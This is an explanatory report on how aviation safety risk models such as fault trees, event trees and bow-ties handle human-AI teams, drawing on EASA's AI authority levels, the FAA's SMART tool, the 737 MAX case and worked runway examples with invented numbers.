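# Modelling Human-AI Teams in Aviation Safety Risk Assessment

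## Aviation risk models and human-AI teams

Aviation safety risk assessment involves identifying what could lead to an accident, judging how severe and how likely each outcome would be, and deciding whether that risk is acceptable. Aircraft makers, airlines, airports and air traffic control organisations all do it. They rely on risk models, which describe how accidents can arise, to judge or calculate how likely an accident is. These models usually include equipment, which works or breaks, and people, who make mistakes but also catch other failures before they do harm.

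A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system that share a task and affect each other's decisions. For example, a controller and an AI system that advises on landing order form a team, as do a pilot and an AI system that suggests a diversion airport. The AI system can give wrong advice even when nothing in it has broken, and the person who is supposed to catch the error may well have read the advice before looking at the traffic. To include such a team in a risk model, an analyst has to work out how often the AI is wrong, how often the person corrects it, and what happens to the flight when the error goes uncorrected. Most of the tools available for this are older than the AI systems.

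### Four models of one runway

A maintenance vehicle might drive onto a runway in front of an airliner on final approach. In an October 2026 letter released by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), US lawmakers cited a similar accident at New York's LaGuardia Airport that March, when an Air Canada aircraft and a fire truck collided and two people died.

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. In this example, it is a vehicle on a runway that an aircraft is about to use. Risk combines severity, which is how bad the harm would be, with likelihood, which is how often to expect it per landing, flight hour or year. A barrier is anything, including a person, that is meant to stop the hazard from becoming an accident. The barriers on this runway include red lights across the taxiway, the rule that a driver needs radio clearance to enter, the controller looking out of the tower and the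 crew looking out of the cockpit.

The **risk matrix** is the crudest of the four models. It is a grid of likelihood against severity, and each cell shows how tolerable the risk is. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, gives an example in its *Safety Management Manual*. In that example, a catastrophic outcome is intolerable and requires action if it is "remote" (unlikely but possible). If it is "improbable" (very unlikely), it is tolerable as long as the organisation keeps the risk under control. Assessors agree on the severity of a runway collision, so its rating depends on whether they judge it remote or improbable.

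A **fault tree** replaces the adjective with a calculation. The analyst writes the accident at the top and works backwards through its causes, joining them with two kinds of gate. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough, and for rare events the analyst simply adds their probabilities. An AND gate means that all of them have to occur together, and the analyst multiplies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver enters the runway without clearance ahead of 6 landings in a million, and that a controller wrongly clears a vehicle onto it ahead of another 4. Those go through an OR gate and make 10 in a million. For a collision, the controller must also fail to notice the vehicle in time (1 time in 10) and the crew must fail to see it and break off the landing (1 time in 5). The AND gate gives

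10/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 2 in 10 million landings.

The multiplication is correct only if the 1 in 5 is the crew's failure rate when the controller has already missed the vehicle. Those occasions are foggier than average, because fog hides the vehicle from both the controller and the crew. If the crew's true failure rate on those occasions is 9 in 10, the result is four and a half times as high. Analysts use the term "dependence" for the extent to which one error makes another more or less likely.

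An **event tree** models some of the same events as the fault tree, but in the opposite direction. It starts with the vehicle on the runway and branches forward in time, once for each barrier. In 9 cases out of 10, the controller sees the vehicle and orders the airliner to go around (abandon the landing and climb away). In the remaining case, the crew may still see the vehicle and make a late go-around, or they may miss it and collide with it. With the same invented numbers, 10 million landings produce 100 vehicles on the runway, 90 orderly go-arounds, 8 late ones and 2 collisions. The fault tree gave only the number of collisions. The event tree also gives the number of near misses, which are common enough for an airport to compare with its incident reports.

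A **bow-tie** combines both halves in one diagram. The knot is the moment when control is lost, which here is the vehicle on the runway. The left side shows the threats that could cause it, such as a misheard clearance or a driver lost in the dark, and the barriers that should prevent it. The right side shows the possible consequences and the barriers that should limit them. Most bow-ties contain no numbers. Safety managers use them to see which barriers exist, who is responsible for each one and what could weaken it. The controller appears as a box much like the one for the red lights.

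### Targets for aircraft, judgement for air traffic

Regulators specify how unlikely failures must be in large aeroplanes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does this in the guidance to paragraph 25.1309 of its certification specifications, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a closely matching rule. Both regulate failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aeroplane and its occupants, such as the loss of all displays, whatever combination of faults causes it.

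| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less (10⁻³, a reference value only) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 or less (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 1 in 10 million or less (10⁻⁷) |
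| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 1 in a billion or less (10⁻⁹), and no single failure may cause it |

The last figure is derived from the historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the aeroplane's systems, which makes one per 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aeroplane has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and allotted each a hundredth of that rate.

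Manufacturers cannot demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour by test flying, since a single aeroplane would need more than 110,000 years in the air to log the hours. They calculate it instead, largely with fault trees and the known failure rates of parts. Software has no such rate because it does not wear out, so its developers work to an assurance level, which requires more rigorous design and checking the more severe the effects of a failure could be. The guidance allows an analyst to assume that pilots will respond correctly to a failure, as long as the response takes no exceptional skill or strength and does not keep them from their other safety tasks.

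Air traffic management works differently. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, interviewed ten specialists in aviation safety and AI and found two safety cultures in one industry. Aircraft manufacture and flight operations rely on certification and compliance. One interviewee described a manufacturer that spent five years researching and testing a component, certified it, and then did not want to change it. In air traffic control, many people make decisions by judgement and under time pressure, and the phrase "barely controlled chaos" comes from another interviewee. Air traffic control mainly uses the risk-based processes that ICAO requires under its safety management rules. When an organisation changes a procedure or a tool, it looks for the hazards, estimates the risks and argues about whether the barriers are good enough. Ten interviews, eight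 of them with people in Europe, are weak support for a claim about a whole industry, and Hayes and Skogstad call the study preliminary. But the contrast fits the runway example, where the billion-to-one target applies to the airliner's brakes but not to whether a controller notices a truck.

AI complicates both arrangements. One interviewee warned that every round of training or fine-tuning can create new hazards, which is hard to reconcile with certifying a component only once. Another expected the controller to still see the same information but not know where it came from.

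### Putting a number on human error

The 1 in 10 for the controller in the fault tree is a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. In principle, it is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. But a controller may meet very few vehicles on an active runway in a whole career, so the figure has to come from simulators, similar tasks or expert judgement. Human reliability analysis is the family of methods for identifying human errors and estimating their probabilities, and much of it was developed for nuclear power stations. An analyst typically splits the task into steps, identifies how each could go wrong, takes a base probability and then adjusts it for performance-shaping factors, which are conditions such as time pressure or display quality that raise or lower the chance of error. If the base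 probability of missing the vehicle were 1 in 50 and the analyst judged that fog and heavy traffic together made it five times as likely, the result would be 1 in 10. This estimate is only as accurate as the multiplier, and it no longer applies if an AI system that reports the runway clear is added, because the controller's task has changed.

### Who has authority: EASA's levels

How much an AI system changes a person's task depends largely on what the system may do without human approval. EASA classifies AI systems on this basis, and its paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities described four broad levels (EASA, 2026). Level 0 covers AI that processes information in the background, with no direct user contact and no link to a decision. Each of the other three levels has two sublevels. The table takes its names from EASA's 2023 scheme, as reproduced by Hayes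 and Skogstad, and its account of authority from *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's newest draft.

| Level | What the AI system does | Who holds authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Sharpens what the person perceives | The person, who makes every decision |
| 1B, cognitive assistance | Helps the person choose a decision or an action | The person, who makes every decision |
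| 2A, cooperation | Selects and carries out actions to help the person reach the person's own goal | The AI has partial authority; the person keeps full control and can override it at any moment |
| 2B, collaboration | Pursues a shared goal, shares its picture of the situation and communicates with the person | As at 2A, with more shared work; the person is still predominantly responsible |
| 3A, advanced automation | Makes and carries out decisions | The AI has full authority; a person at a distance can step in when alerted |
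| 3B, advanced automation | Makes and carries out decisions | The AI has full authority, and no person is involved |

EASA (2026) proposes new wording for Level 3, the top of its AI scale, in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI. In the 2023 scheme, a human could override the AI's decisions at Level 3A, but nobody could at 3B. The new wording depends instead on where the person is. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft also provides for "delegated oversight", in which a separate technical system takes the place of the human overseer. EASA published the draft in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It is still provisional, and a concept paper is not binding. EASA had also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and a further proposal would tie them into existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.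 Hayes and Skogstad report that EASA expects Level 3 in 2035 at the earliest.

EASA assesses a system's safety impact separately from its level of authority, so a 1B system that advises on a critical task can call for more scrutiny than a 2A system on a trivial one. Formal authority also does not determine who influences a decision. EASA reserves the phrase "human-AI teaming" for level 2, but a controller who reads a 1B system's recommendation before deciding is in a human-AI team in the ordinary sense, and EASA warns that people may trust an AI system's output too much or too little.

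### What is in use at the end of 2026

Very little of this has reached live operations. In *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) reported that, as of July 2026, no AI-based system with a medium level of automation was active in aviation, and that AI for cockpits and air traffic control rooms was still in research and development. They therefore had to test their assessment method on a prototype, a runway sequencing assistant called ISA. Hayes and Skogstad had also found that AI was confined to uses that are not safety-critical, and that no machine learning was allowed to take place in flight.

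Eleven weeks after Stroeve and colleagues published, the FAA, which runs US air traffic control as well as regulating aviation, put its Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) system into limited use around Washington on 21 September (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, to predict where congestion will build up, hours or days ahead. It then gives advice about schedules and routes. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee that this meant "adjusting departure times, routes, and timing at designated points enroute" (quoted in Airways, *FAA Prepares to Field SMART in Washington in First Operational Deployment*). The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls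 the system "a planning layer" that works alongside existing ones. A start-up, Air Space Intelligence, has a 12-year contract worth $875 million to build it. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, who plan and follow flights from the ground, already use a similar AI decision aid, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026).

Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, describes how FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's national Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center forwards them to individual air traffic control facilities, where local managers decide whether to act on them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Ars Technica, as quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), instead reports that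 local controllers accept or decline the advice. This difference matters for a risk model because managers and controllers have different information and different amounts of time. In both accounts people make every decision, and SMART would be a level 1B system on EASA's scale.

So SMART does not contradict what Stroeve and colleagues wrote about medium levels of automation, but it does mean that AI advice now affects live traffic, through planning rather than at the desk where a controller speaks to pilots. A wrong recommendation would not by itself put two aircraft on a collision course. It would be more likely to cause harm indirectly, if a bad forecast sent more aircraft into a piece of airspace than its controllers could comfortably handle and they made errors more often as a result.

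On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en route control centres. By the agency's figures, SMART had by then helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of about 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel. This averages fewer than four flights a day. The figures cover only efficiency and do not include how many recommendations were wrong or rejected by staff. Three days later, a failure in air traffic control communications stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that officials traced the failure to ageing equipment and not to SMART.

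There is less evidence on safety. In the October letter, more than two dozen lawmakers wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and that front-line staff had heard of the launch only a few days ahead or not at all. Other members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office for an audit. Ortutay and Funk (2026) reported in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* that these members worried the software might interfere with the decisions of experienced controllers or "hallucinate safety-critical information". These politicians' complaints about missing documents do not show that the system is unsafe. The FAA's November announcement did not answer the questions about testing and training. The lawmakers had also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation period. If that period began at the launch, the national expansion came on day 50.

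## Why standard risk models misrepresent human-AI teams

If the FAA had given lawmakers a safety assessment of SMART, the assessment's value would have depended on its risk model. Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties make simplifying assumptions that suit a hydraulic pump better than a controller with an AI adviser. They usually assume that each part either works or fails, that failures are independent, that a person acting as a barrier is equally effective at all times, that events follow one order, and that the system does not change after it is assessed. A human-AI team can violate all five assumptions, and adding branches to the tree corrects for only some of the violations.

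### Wrong advice from working equipment

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on the US version of paragraph 25.1309, defines a failure as an event after which a part no longer functions as intended, and an error as a mistake by a pilot, a mechanic or a designer. Errors can cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures.

Bad AI advice fits neither definition well. Suppose an AI system recommends a landing order that puts a light aircraft too close behind a heavy one, whose wake could roll it over. The computer, the software and the radar feed are all working as intended, and there may be no design mistake to correct. If the developers expected the system to be right 98 times in 100, and it is, the two wrong answers are part of its normal performance. An analyst cannot use the hardware's failure rate to predict them.

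Stroeve and colleagues trace the problem to the origins of fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each part can fail and the consequences. Engineers developed both methods for physical parts, whose failures can be counted. Stroeve and colleagues argue that safety depends on more than the AI system itself. The same recommendation can be harmless or dangerous depending on who receives it, the procedures and the traffic.

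Correct advice can also be useless. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) uses an imaginary airport where an AI system recommends landing sequences to a controller. The possible failures it considers include a sequence that keeps changing and one that the controller cannot understand. A good recommendation has no benefit if the controller cannot make sense of it in time, but a tree with one box for "AI fails" would count this case as a success.

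### Errors with a shared cause

Analysts who assume that a person and an AI assistant miss hazards independently can multiply their miss rates. In one example from *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), the person spots 80% of hazards and the assistant spots 70%, so the chance that both miss a hazard is 20% × 30%, or 6%. The team then appears to miss 14 percentage points fewer hazards than the person alone. But as in the runway example, the misses may not be independent, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, depending on how often the two miss the same hazards. The calculation also assumes that the person still spots 80% of hazards when working with the assistant.

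A bad radar feed can cause both the controller and the AI system to make errors, and the FAA's list of common causes includes sensors that supply several systems. The AI's error can also cause the controller's, if the controller looks at the traffic expecting the AI's recommendation to be right.

The FAA treats any set of equipment failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it allows no single failure to be catastrophic. If the same rule applied to human-AI teams, a wrong recommendation from the AI and the controller's acceptance of it would count as one failure, and the controller would count as a separate barrier only with evidence of independence. Regulators are less strict about people, and generally let manufacturers assume that a trained crew will respond correctly.

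### The pilot response assumed for the 737 MAX

Boeing relied on such an assumption for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which used no AI. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the tail stabiliser to push the nose down. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from one sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

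Boeing's safety assessment rated unwanted MCAS activation "major", two levels below catastrophic, and the rating depended on what pilots would do. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it immediately with the ordinary controls and, if it continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. That procedure includes switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

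Boeing also tested the failure on pilots in a simulator. They saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers had moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the false sensor reading that might cause the movement, so the simulator left out the reading's other effects. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the left and right instruments disagreed about airspeed and altitude. The same false reading therefore created the hazard and made it harder for the crew to recognise.

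Three crews faced this combination. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft on its second-to-last flight. They countered several nose-down movements, switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. They finished the flight using the manual trim wheel. On the aircraft's final flight, the crew of flight 610 countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim. Flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before the crash.

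The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are far too few to estimate a human error probability, but only one landed safely, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which the crew always succeeds.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing, and then the makers of other large US-certified aeroplanes, to examine how all the alerts that might accompany a failure would affect the pilots' response. It asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators, to develop sound methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and to write those methods into its rules. Finally, it asked for design standards for systems that show a crew which problem to deal with first, and then for a requirement to install those systems.

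Congress changed the law in December 2020, and the U.S. Code now requires assumptions about pilot response to rest on test data, analysis or another technical form of validation, and to reflect expert consensus on realistic response times. The FAA's *N 8110.118*, a notice on safety-critical information, covers what manufacturers must disclose about systems that change the flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA also now has airline pilots fly alongside test pilots when it evaluates training needs, according to Aviation Week's *New FAA Policy Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*.

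Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, which replaced a version from 1988, manufacturers should now verify that pilots will recognise each alert and can reasonably be expected to act in time. They should also consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and they should not use crew action as a substitute for proper design. These are improvements, but the FAA still does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. If the alerts are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, an analyst may assume that the crew takes the corrective action. The human barrier therefore still has a fixed strength of 100% in the calculation.

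The rule that the FAA issued with this guidance mostly concerns hidden equipment failures. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) names four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, none of them from the 2019 report. The new law and guidance address some of the same issues as that report, so its absence from the list does not mean the FAA ignored it.

Manufacturers have also proposed methods. Their trade body, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), reviewed the MAX recommendations (GAMA, 2023). Its *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) sets out a method for predicting crew errors, which GAMA submitted to the US, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators. Its *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) gives guidance on choosing representative pilots for tests, a subject on which GAMA found that existing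 guidance lacked detail. All three documents are industry proposals, not rules.

An AI adviser can also change the strength of the human barrier over time. At the imaginary airport in *Left shifting analysis*, a controller who keeps receiving incomprehensible recommendations may start to ignore the system without trying to understand it. A long run of good advice could instead lead to over-reliance, which means following AI advice that the person could and should have rejected. In both cases, the controller's chance of catching an error depends partly on the AI's past performance, which a single figure in a fault tree cannot represent.

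### Loops, retraining and new habits

An event tree usually has a single branch for whether the crew corrected a problem. The crew of flight 610 made many corrections that would each count as a success. Each time the pilots stopped trimming, MCAS moved the stabiliser again after five seconds if the sensor still gave a high reading. No single movement explains the crash, so the tree would have to represent the pilots and MCAS repeatedly counteracting each other for minutes.

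AI advice can create feedback loops even when nothing has failed. For example, a controller swaps two aircraft in a landing sequence, the system recalculates and recommends a different order, and the controller has to reconsider with less time left. Stroeve and colleagues argue that a safety assessment has to include such feedback during normal operation as well as after failures. They also argue that a conventional hazard assessment produces design requirements without showing whether the whole operation is safe enough.

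The assessment can also go out of date when the system is retrained or when the way it is used changes. Even an unchanged system can perform worse if a new airport procedure takes it outside its operating domain, the conditions for which it was designed and approved. The people using it will also develop habits that nobody saw in the trials.

Reassessing risk after every change can still carry over old assumptions about how pilots will respond, as happened with MCAS. In March 2016, Boeing revised the function to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator, and the "major" rating stayed the same.

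Reports from daily operation might have cast doubt on that assumption. A committee advised the FAA to have manufacturers share the assumptions in their safety assessments with operators, and to use the operators' feedback to check them (FAA, 2022). The agency replied that it would evaluate existing regulations, policy and industry standards (FAA, 2022). For AI systems that keep learning in service, this feedback would have to be more or less continuous. Stroeve and colleagues excluded these systems and generative AI from their framework.

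### The SafeTeam workshop

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) hosted a workshop on 16 and 17 September 2024 where 21 members of SafeTeam considered whether bow-ties suited the AI tools they were developing. SafeTeam is an EU-funded project on digital assistants for aviation. One of its tools predicts unstable approaches, in which an aircraft comes in to land too fast, too high or badly lined up, and another assists en route controllers.

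The SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025) reports that workshop participants learned to build a bow-tie and then applied the method to one of SafeTeam's AI tools. They found that it showed simple chains of cause and effect well but was much weaker on behaviour that is probabilistic, changes over time or emerges from the interaction of several parts, especially in systems that learn.

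On the second day, the groups looked for human-factors risks in a SafeTeam tool and worked on where to put them in a bow-tie diagram. The interaction between people and machines added more complexity than the diagram could handle. The workshop concluded that the bow-tie is "not an appropriate technique" for higher levels of automation.

This was expert judgement, not a measured comparison of methods. The SafeTeam Consortium does not report testing a second method on the same tools or counting the hazards that the bow-ties missed. It says the tools were not mature enough to establish which method would work best. The CAA's subject experts have not formally reviewed or endorsed the recommendations. The agenda had participants learn the basics in the morning and apply them to AI after lunch, so inexperience may explain some of the difficulty.

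The recommendations are not entirely consistent either. The consortium suggests fault trees and FMEA for the same tools, for example to trace a false reading back to the system's design, its data or its interaction with the user. But the left side of a bow-tie follows much the same logic as a fault tree, so if that logic rules out bow-ties for AI, it should count against fault trees as well. It would make more sense to say that neither is enough alone. The consortium also suggests methods such as STPA and FRAM, which examine interactions instead of chains of failures.

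### What extra branches can repair

Standard models have considerable advantages. A regulator, an accident investigator or a controller can follow a fault tree line by line and dispute a number in it. Analysts can also represent some of the difficulties with AI in a bow-tie by attaching "escalation factors", which are conditions that weaken a barrier. These could include "the controller has already read the AI's advice".

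Many of the limits also predate AI. In 1998, an advisory group warned the FAA that methods suited to simple systems might not cover highly integrated ones. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, which the NTSB cited in its MAX report, found no available method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. Stroeve and colleagues accept that the limits apply without AI and say only that AI may make them worse. Analysts also do not have to restrict equipment to two states. For example, the FAA lists false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction as possible failures of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind.

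The runway example from earlier shows how an extra branch works. In 10 million landings there were 100 vehicles on the runway, and the controller missed 10. Now add an AI system that watches the runway, again with invented numbers. It warns of 95 vehicles and wrongly reports the runway clear for the other 5. Suppose the controller misses 1 vehicle in 50 after a warning, but 1 in 2 after a report that the runway is clear. The expected number of missed vehicles is

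95 × 1/50 + 5 × 1/2 = 1.9 + 2.5 = 4.4.

The AI cuts misses by more than half, and most of the remaining misses come from the five cases it got wrong. The tree can easily represent this if someone can justify the 1 in 2 figure.

| Assumption | What extra branches can do | What remains unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| A part works or fails | Separate correct, wrong, late and incomprehensible advice | Kinds of bad advice that nobody thought of |
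| Failures are independent | Give the person a different error probability after good and bad advice | Shared causes missing from the tree |
| The human barrier has a fixed strength | Separate a few conditions, such as high and low workload | Trust that changes with experience |
| Events follow one order | Write out a short loop step by step | Long loops and people and systems acting at the same time |
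| The assessed system stays in service | Almost nothing | Retraining, new conditions and new habits, which require monitoring and reassessment |

Adding branches corrects the first two assumptions fairly well, the third partly and the last two hardly at all. It also requires more data, since five kinds of advice, three levels of workload and three levels of trust give 45 combinations, each with its own human error probability. Loops are even harder to represent with branches. If the pilots could counter each of 20 nose-down movements either fully or partly, an event tree would need more than a million paths, too many for anyone to check line by line.

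## Four ways to represent an AI decision-maker

Before adding branches for bad advice, the analyst has to decide how to represent the AI system in the model. It could be a piece of equipment that sometimes fails, a condition that changes how well the controller works, a crew member with its own kinds of error, or an agent that takes in information, updates its picture of the traffic and acts. These representations require different data and can give different results.

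At an airport that uses one runway for both take-offs and landings, an AI system might advise the controller whether to let a waiting aircraft depart before an arrival on final approach. If the gap is too short, the AI should advise holding the departure. If it recommends letting the departure go and the controller agrees, the departing aircraft may still be on the runway when the arrival gets there, forcing the arriving crew to go around. Developers are working on similar tools. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes an AI assistant called TADA that helps controllers achieve planned arrival sequences. LiU's *HAIKU*, a project page from Linköping University in Sweden, lists an assistant for tower controllers among six planned uses.

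Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is too short 10,000 times a year. Without the AI, the controller clears the departure anyway in 1 of every 200 cases, making 50 bad clearances a year. The AI gives the right advice in 9,900 cases and the wrong advice in 100.

### A component with a failure probability

An analyst who treats the AI as a component needs its failure probability (here 1 in 100) and the probability that the controller accepts wrong advice (say 1 in 10). The fault tree then gives

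10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 10 bad clearances a year.

One expert whom Hayes and Skogstad interviewed recommended thinking this way. Engineers know the mean time between failures of a light bulb, and the interviewee expected to know similar characteristics of a machine learning component. The aircraft's designer would then have to work out whether that performance met the safety requirements.

The approach works best when the AI has a narrow job. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes a machine learning program that controlled the level of a tank in the chemical industry, where a conventional controller could not be used. If designers restrict such a program's inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for that use, and a separate safety system can limit the harm if it fails. Bye calls this confinement. The runway adviser is harder to confine because its output goes to a person,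 who may use it in ways that nobody tested.

Bye also notes that an AI engineer may be satisfied with 94% correct answers, while nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. An adviser that is wrong 1 time in 100 falls far short of that standard, so the safety argument would have to rely mainly on the controller or on other equipment.

The fault tree also counts only the bad clearances that begin with wrong advice. It leaves out wrongful overrides, in which a controller rejects correct AI advice and does something worse, such as letting a departure go when the AI has advised holding it.

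### A performance-shaping factor

The analyst can instead start with the controller and treat the AI as part of the working conditions, like fog or a cluttered display. The base probability of a bad clearance is 1 in 200. Suppose correct advice cuts it to a fifth of that, or 1 in 1,000, while wrong advice makes it 20 times as likely, or 1 in 10. The total is

9,900 × 1/1,000 + 100 × 1/10 = 9.9 + 10, or about 20 bad clearances a year.

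The fault tree accounted for only half of these. It also had no figure for the controller working alone, so it could not show that the AI had reduced bad clearances from 50 to 20.

The analyst needs separate multipliers for correct and wrong advice, as well as the AI's error rate. A single multiplier of 0.4 for "AI adviser available" is valid only while the AI is wrong 1 time in 100. If a new departure procedure raised the error rate to 3 in 100, there would be about 40 bad clearances a year, and at about 4 in 100 the AI would bring no benefit.

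Bye, who works on nuclear safety in Norway, presented the paper in July 2026 at PSAM 18, a conference on probabilistic safety assessment. Bye considers whether analysts can examine an AI system by itself or must treat the person and the AI as one system. The answer depends largely on whether the AI is inside the "control loop", meaning the functions that directly influence the plant in real time. An AI system that helps engineers plan maintenance is outside the loop, and the engineers have time to check its output. One that helps operators diagnose a fault is inside the loop, and Bye wants developers to validate the whole system together with its users.

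Bye suggests that AI may not create failure modes beyond those of earlier automation, because the person's role matters more than how engineers implemented the technology. Human reliability analysis methods that start with the human should therefore still work. However, Bye hedges this conclusion with a "maybe", offers no data, and is writing about another industry. The multipliers also depend on the controller's trust in the AI, which Bye notes may not match the AI's accuracy, so an analyst cannot take them from a study of display quality.

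This representation does not explain why the AI is wrong. It also stops working if the AI gives the clearance itself, because there is then no human decision to apply the multiplier to.

### A crew member with its own error types

The analyst can also split the AI's job into steps, as human reliability analysis does with a person's. The AI has to locate both aircraft, predict when the arrival will reach the runway, predict how long the departure will need, recommend an order, and withdraw the recommendation if the situation changes. Suppose the 100 wrong recommendations have three causes:

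| What went wrong | Wrong recommendations | Controller accepts | Bad clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI used an out-of-date speed for the arrival | 30 | 1 in 5 | 6 |
| The AI underestimated how long the departure would take to line up | 50 | 1 in 25 | 2 |
| The AI failed to withdraw advice that had been correct earlier | 20 | 1 in 10 | 2 |

The total is still 10 bad clearances, but the airport can now see which errors lead to them. The controller often accepts an error caused by the out-of-date speed because the controller's display has the same speed, whereas a slow departure is easy to see from the tower. Eliminating the AI's most common error would prevent only 2 of the 10 bad clearances.

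This approach needs more data. The analyst must have a frequency and an acceptance rate for every type of error, and for rare types both may be guesses. Comparing the AI to a colleague can also mislead, because a human colleague who is unsure may hesitate or ask a question, while an AI system may display wrong and right recommendations in the same way. The list of steps also leaves out any work the analyst didn't think to write down.

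### An agent with inputs, internal states and actions

In an agent-based model, the AI has inputs such as radar positions, internal states such as a predicted arrival time, and rules for when to display, change or withdraw a recommendation. The controller and the two flight crews are also agents. Wrong advice can arise in the simulation when the AI's internal state no longer matches the traffic, so the analyst does not have to enter a probability for it.

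Suppose the arrival is 4 nautical miles from the runway and the AI estimates its speed at 140 knots, so it would reach the runway in 103 seconds. The departure needs 85 seconds from its takeoff clearance to get clear of the runway. The AI predicts 18 seconds to spare and recommends clearing the departure for takeoff. In fact, the arrival is flying at 160 knots and needs only 90 seconds. If the controller gives the clearance after 3 seconds, the departure is clear of the runway 2 seconds before the arrival reaches it. If another radio call delays the clearance until 12 seconds have passed, the departure needs 7 seconds more than it has. The advice was wrong and the controller accepted it in both cases, so the earlier calculations would treat them alike.

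A simulation runs the situation many times with different speeds and delays, and returns how often the aircraft come too close and under what circumstances. The analyst has to supply rules and timings for everyone involved. The simulation leaves out any behaviour those rules do not allow, and it is much harder to check by hand than a fault tree.

The model can also keep the AI's picture of the traffic separate from the controller's, which is useful because the two can diverge. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed a decade of research in *Toward shared situational awareness in human-AI hybrid intelligence* and concluded that people and AI systems first align their pictures of a situation, which then change through divergence, negotiation and repair. A multiplier for "AI advice" cannot represent that process.

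Stroeve, Blom and Bakker (2013), in *Contrasting safety assessments of a runway incursion scenario*, assessed one scenario with both an event tree and an agent-based model. The two models gave considerably different accounts of how human operators and technical systems affected the accident risk. In the agent-based model, the risk came from all the interactions together and could not be inferred from the performance of any one person or system. This is evidence from a single scenario that the extra work of agent-based modelling can change the result, but not that it makes the result more accurate.

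### Whose error is it?

US law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft and the final authority over it. Hayes and Skogstad expect this to stay the same in the short term, while AI only advises and assists. Their interviewees disagreed about what should happen later. Some considered AI an engineering component and wanted its designer to be responsible for it. One warned that if people think of AI as a person, like a pilot, it becomes unclear who is responsible when something extreme happens. Others thought making the designer responsible was not a reasonable way forward. One of them said that "the human still needs to have safety agency", even if the pilot or controller moves into a more supervisory role.

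Hayes and Skogstad do not say how many of the six engineers and four human factors specialists took each side. The disagreement is still useful to an analyst because it changes what counts as an error.

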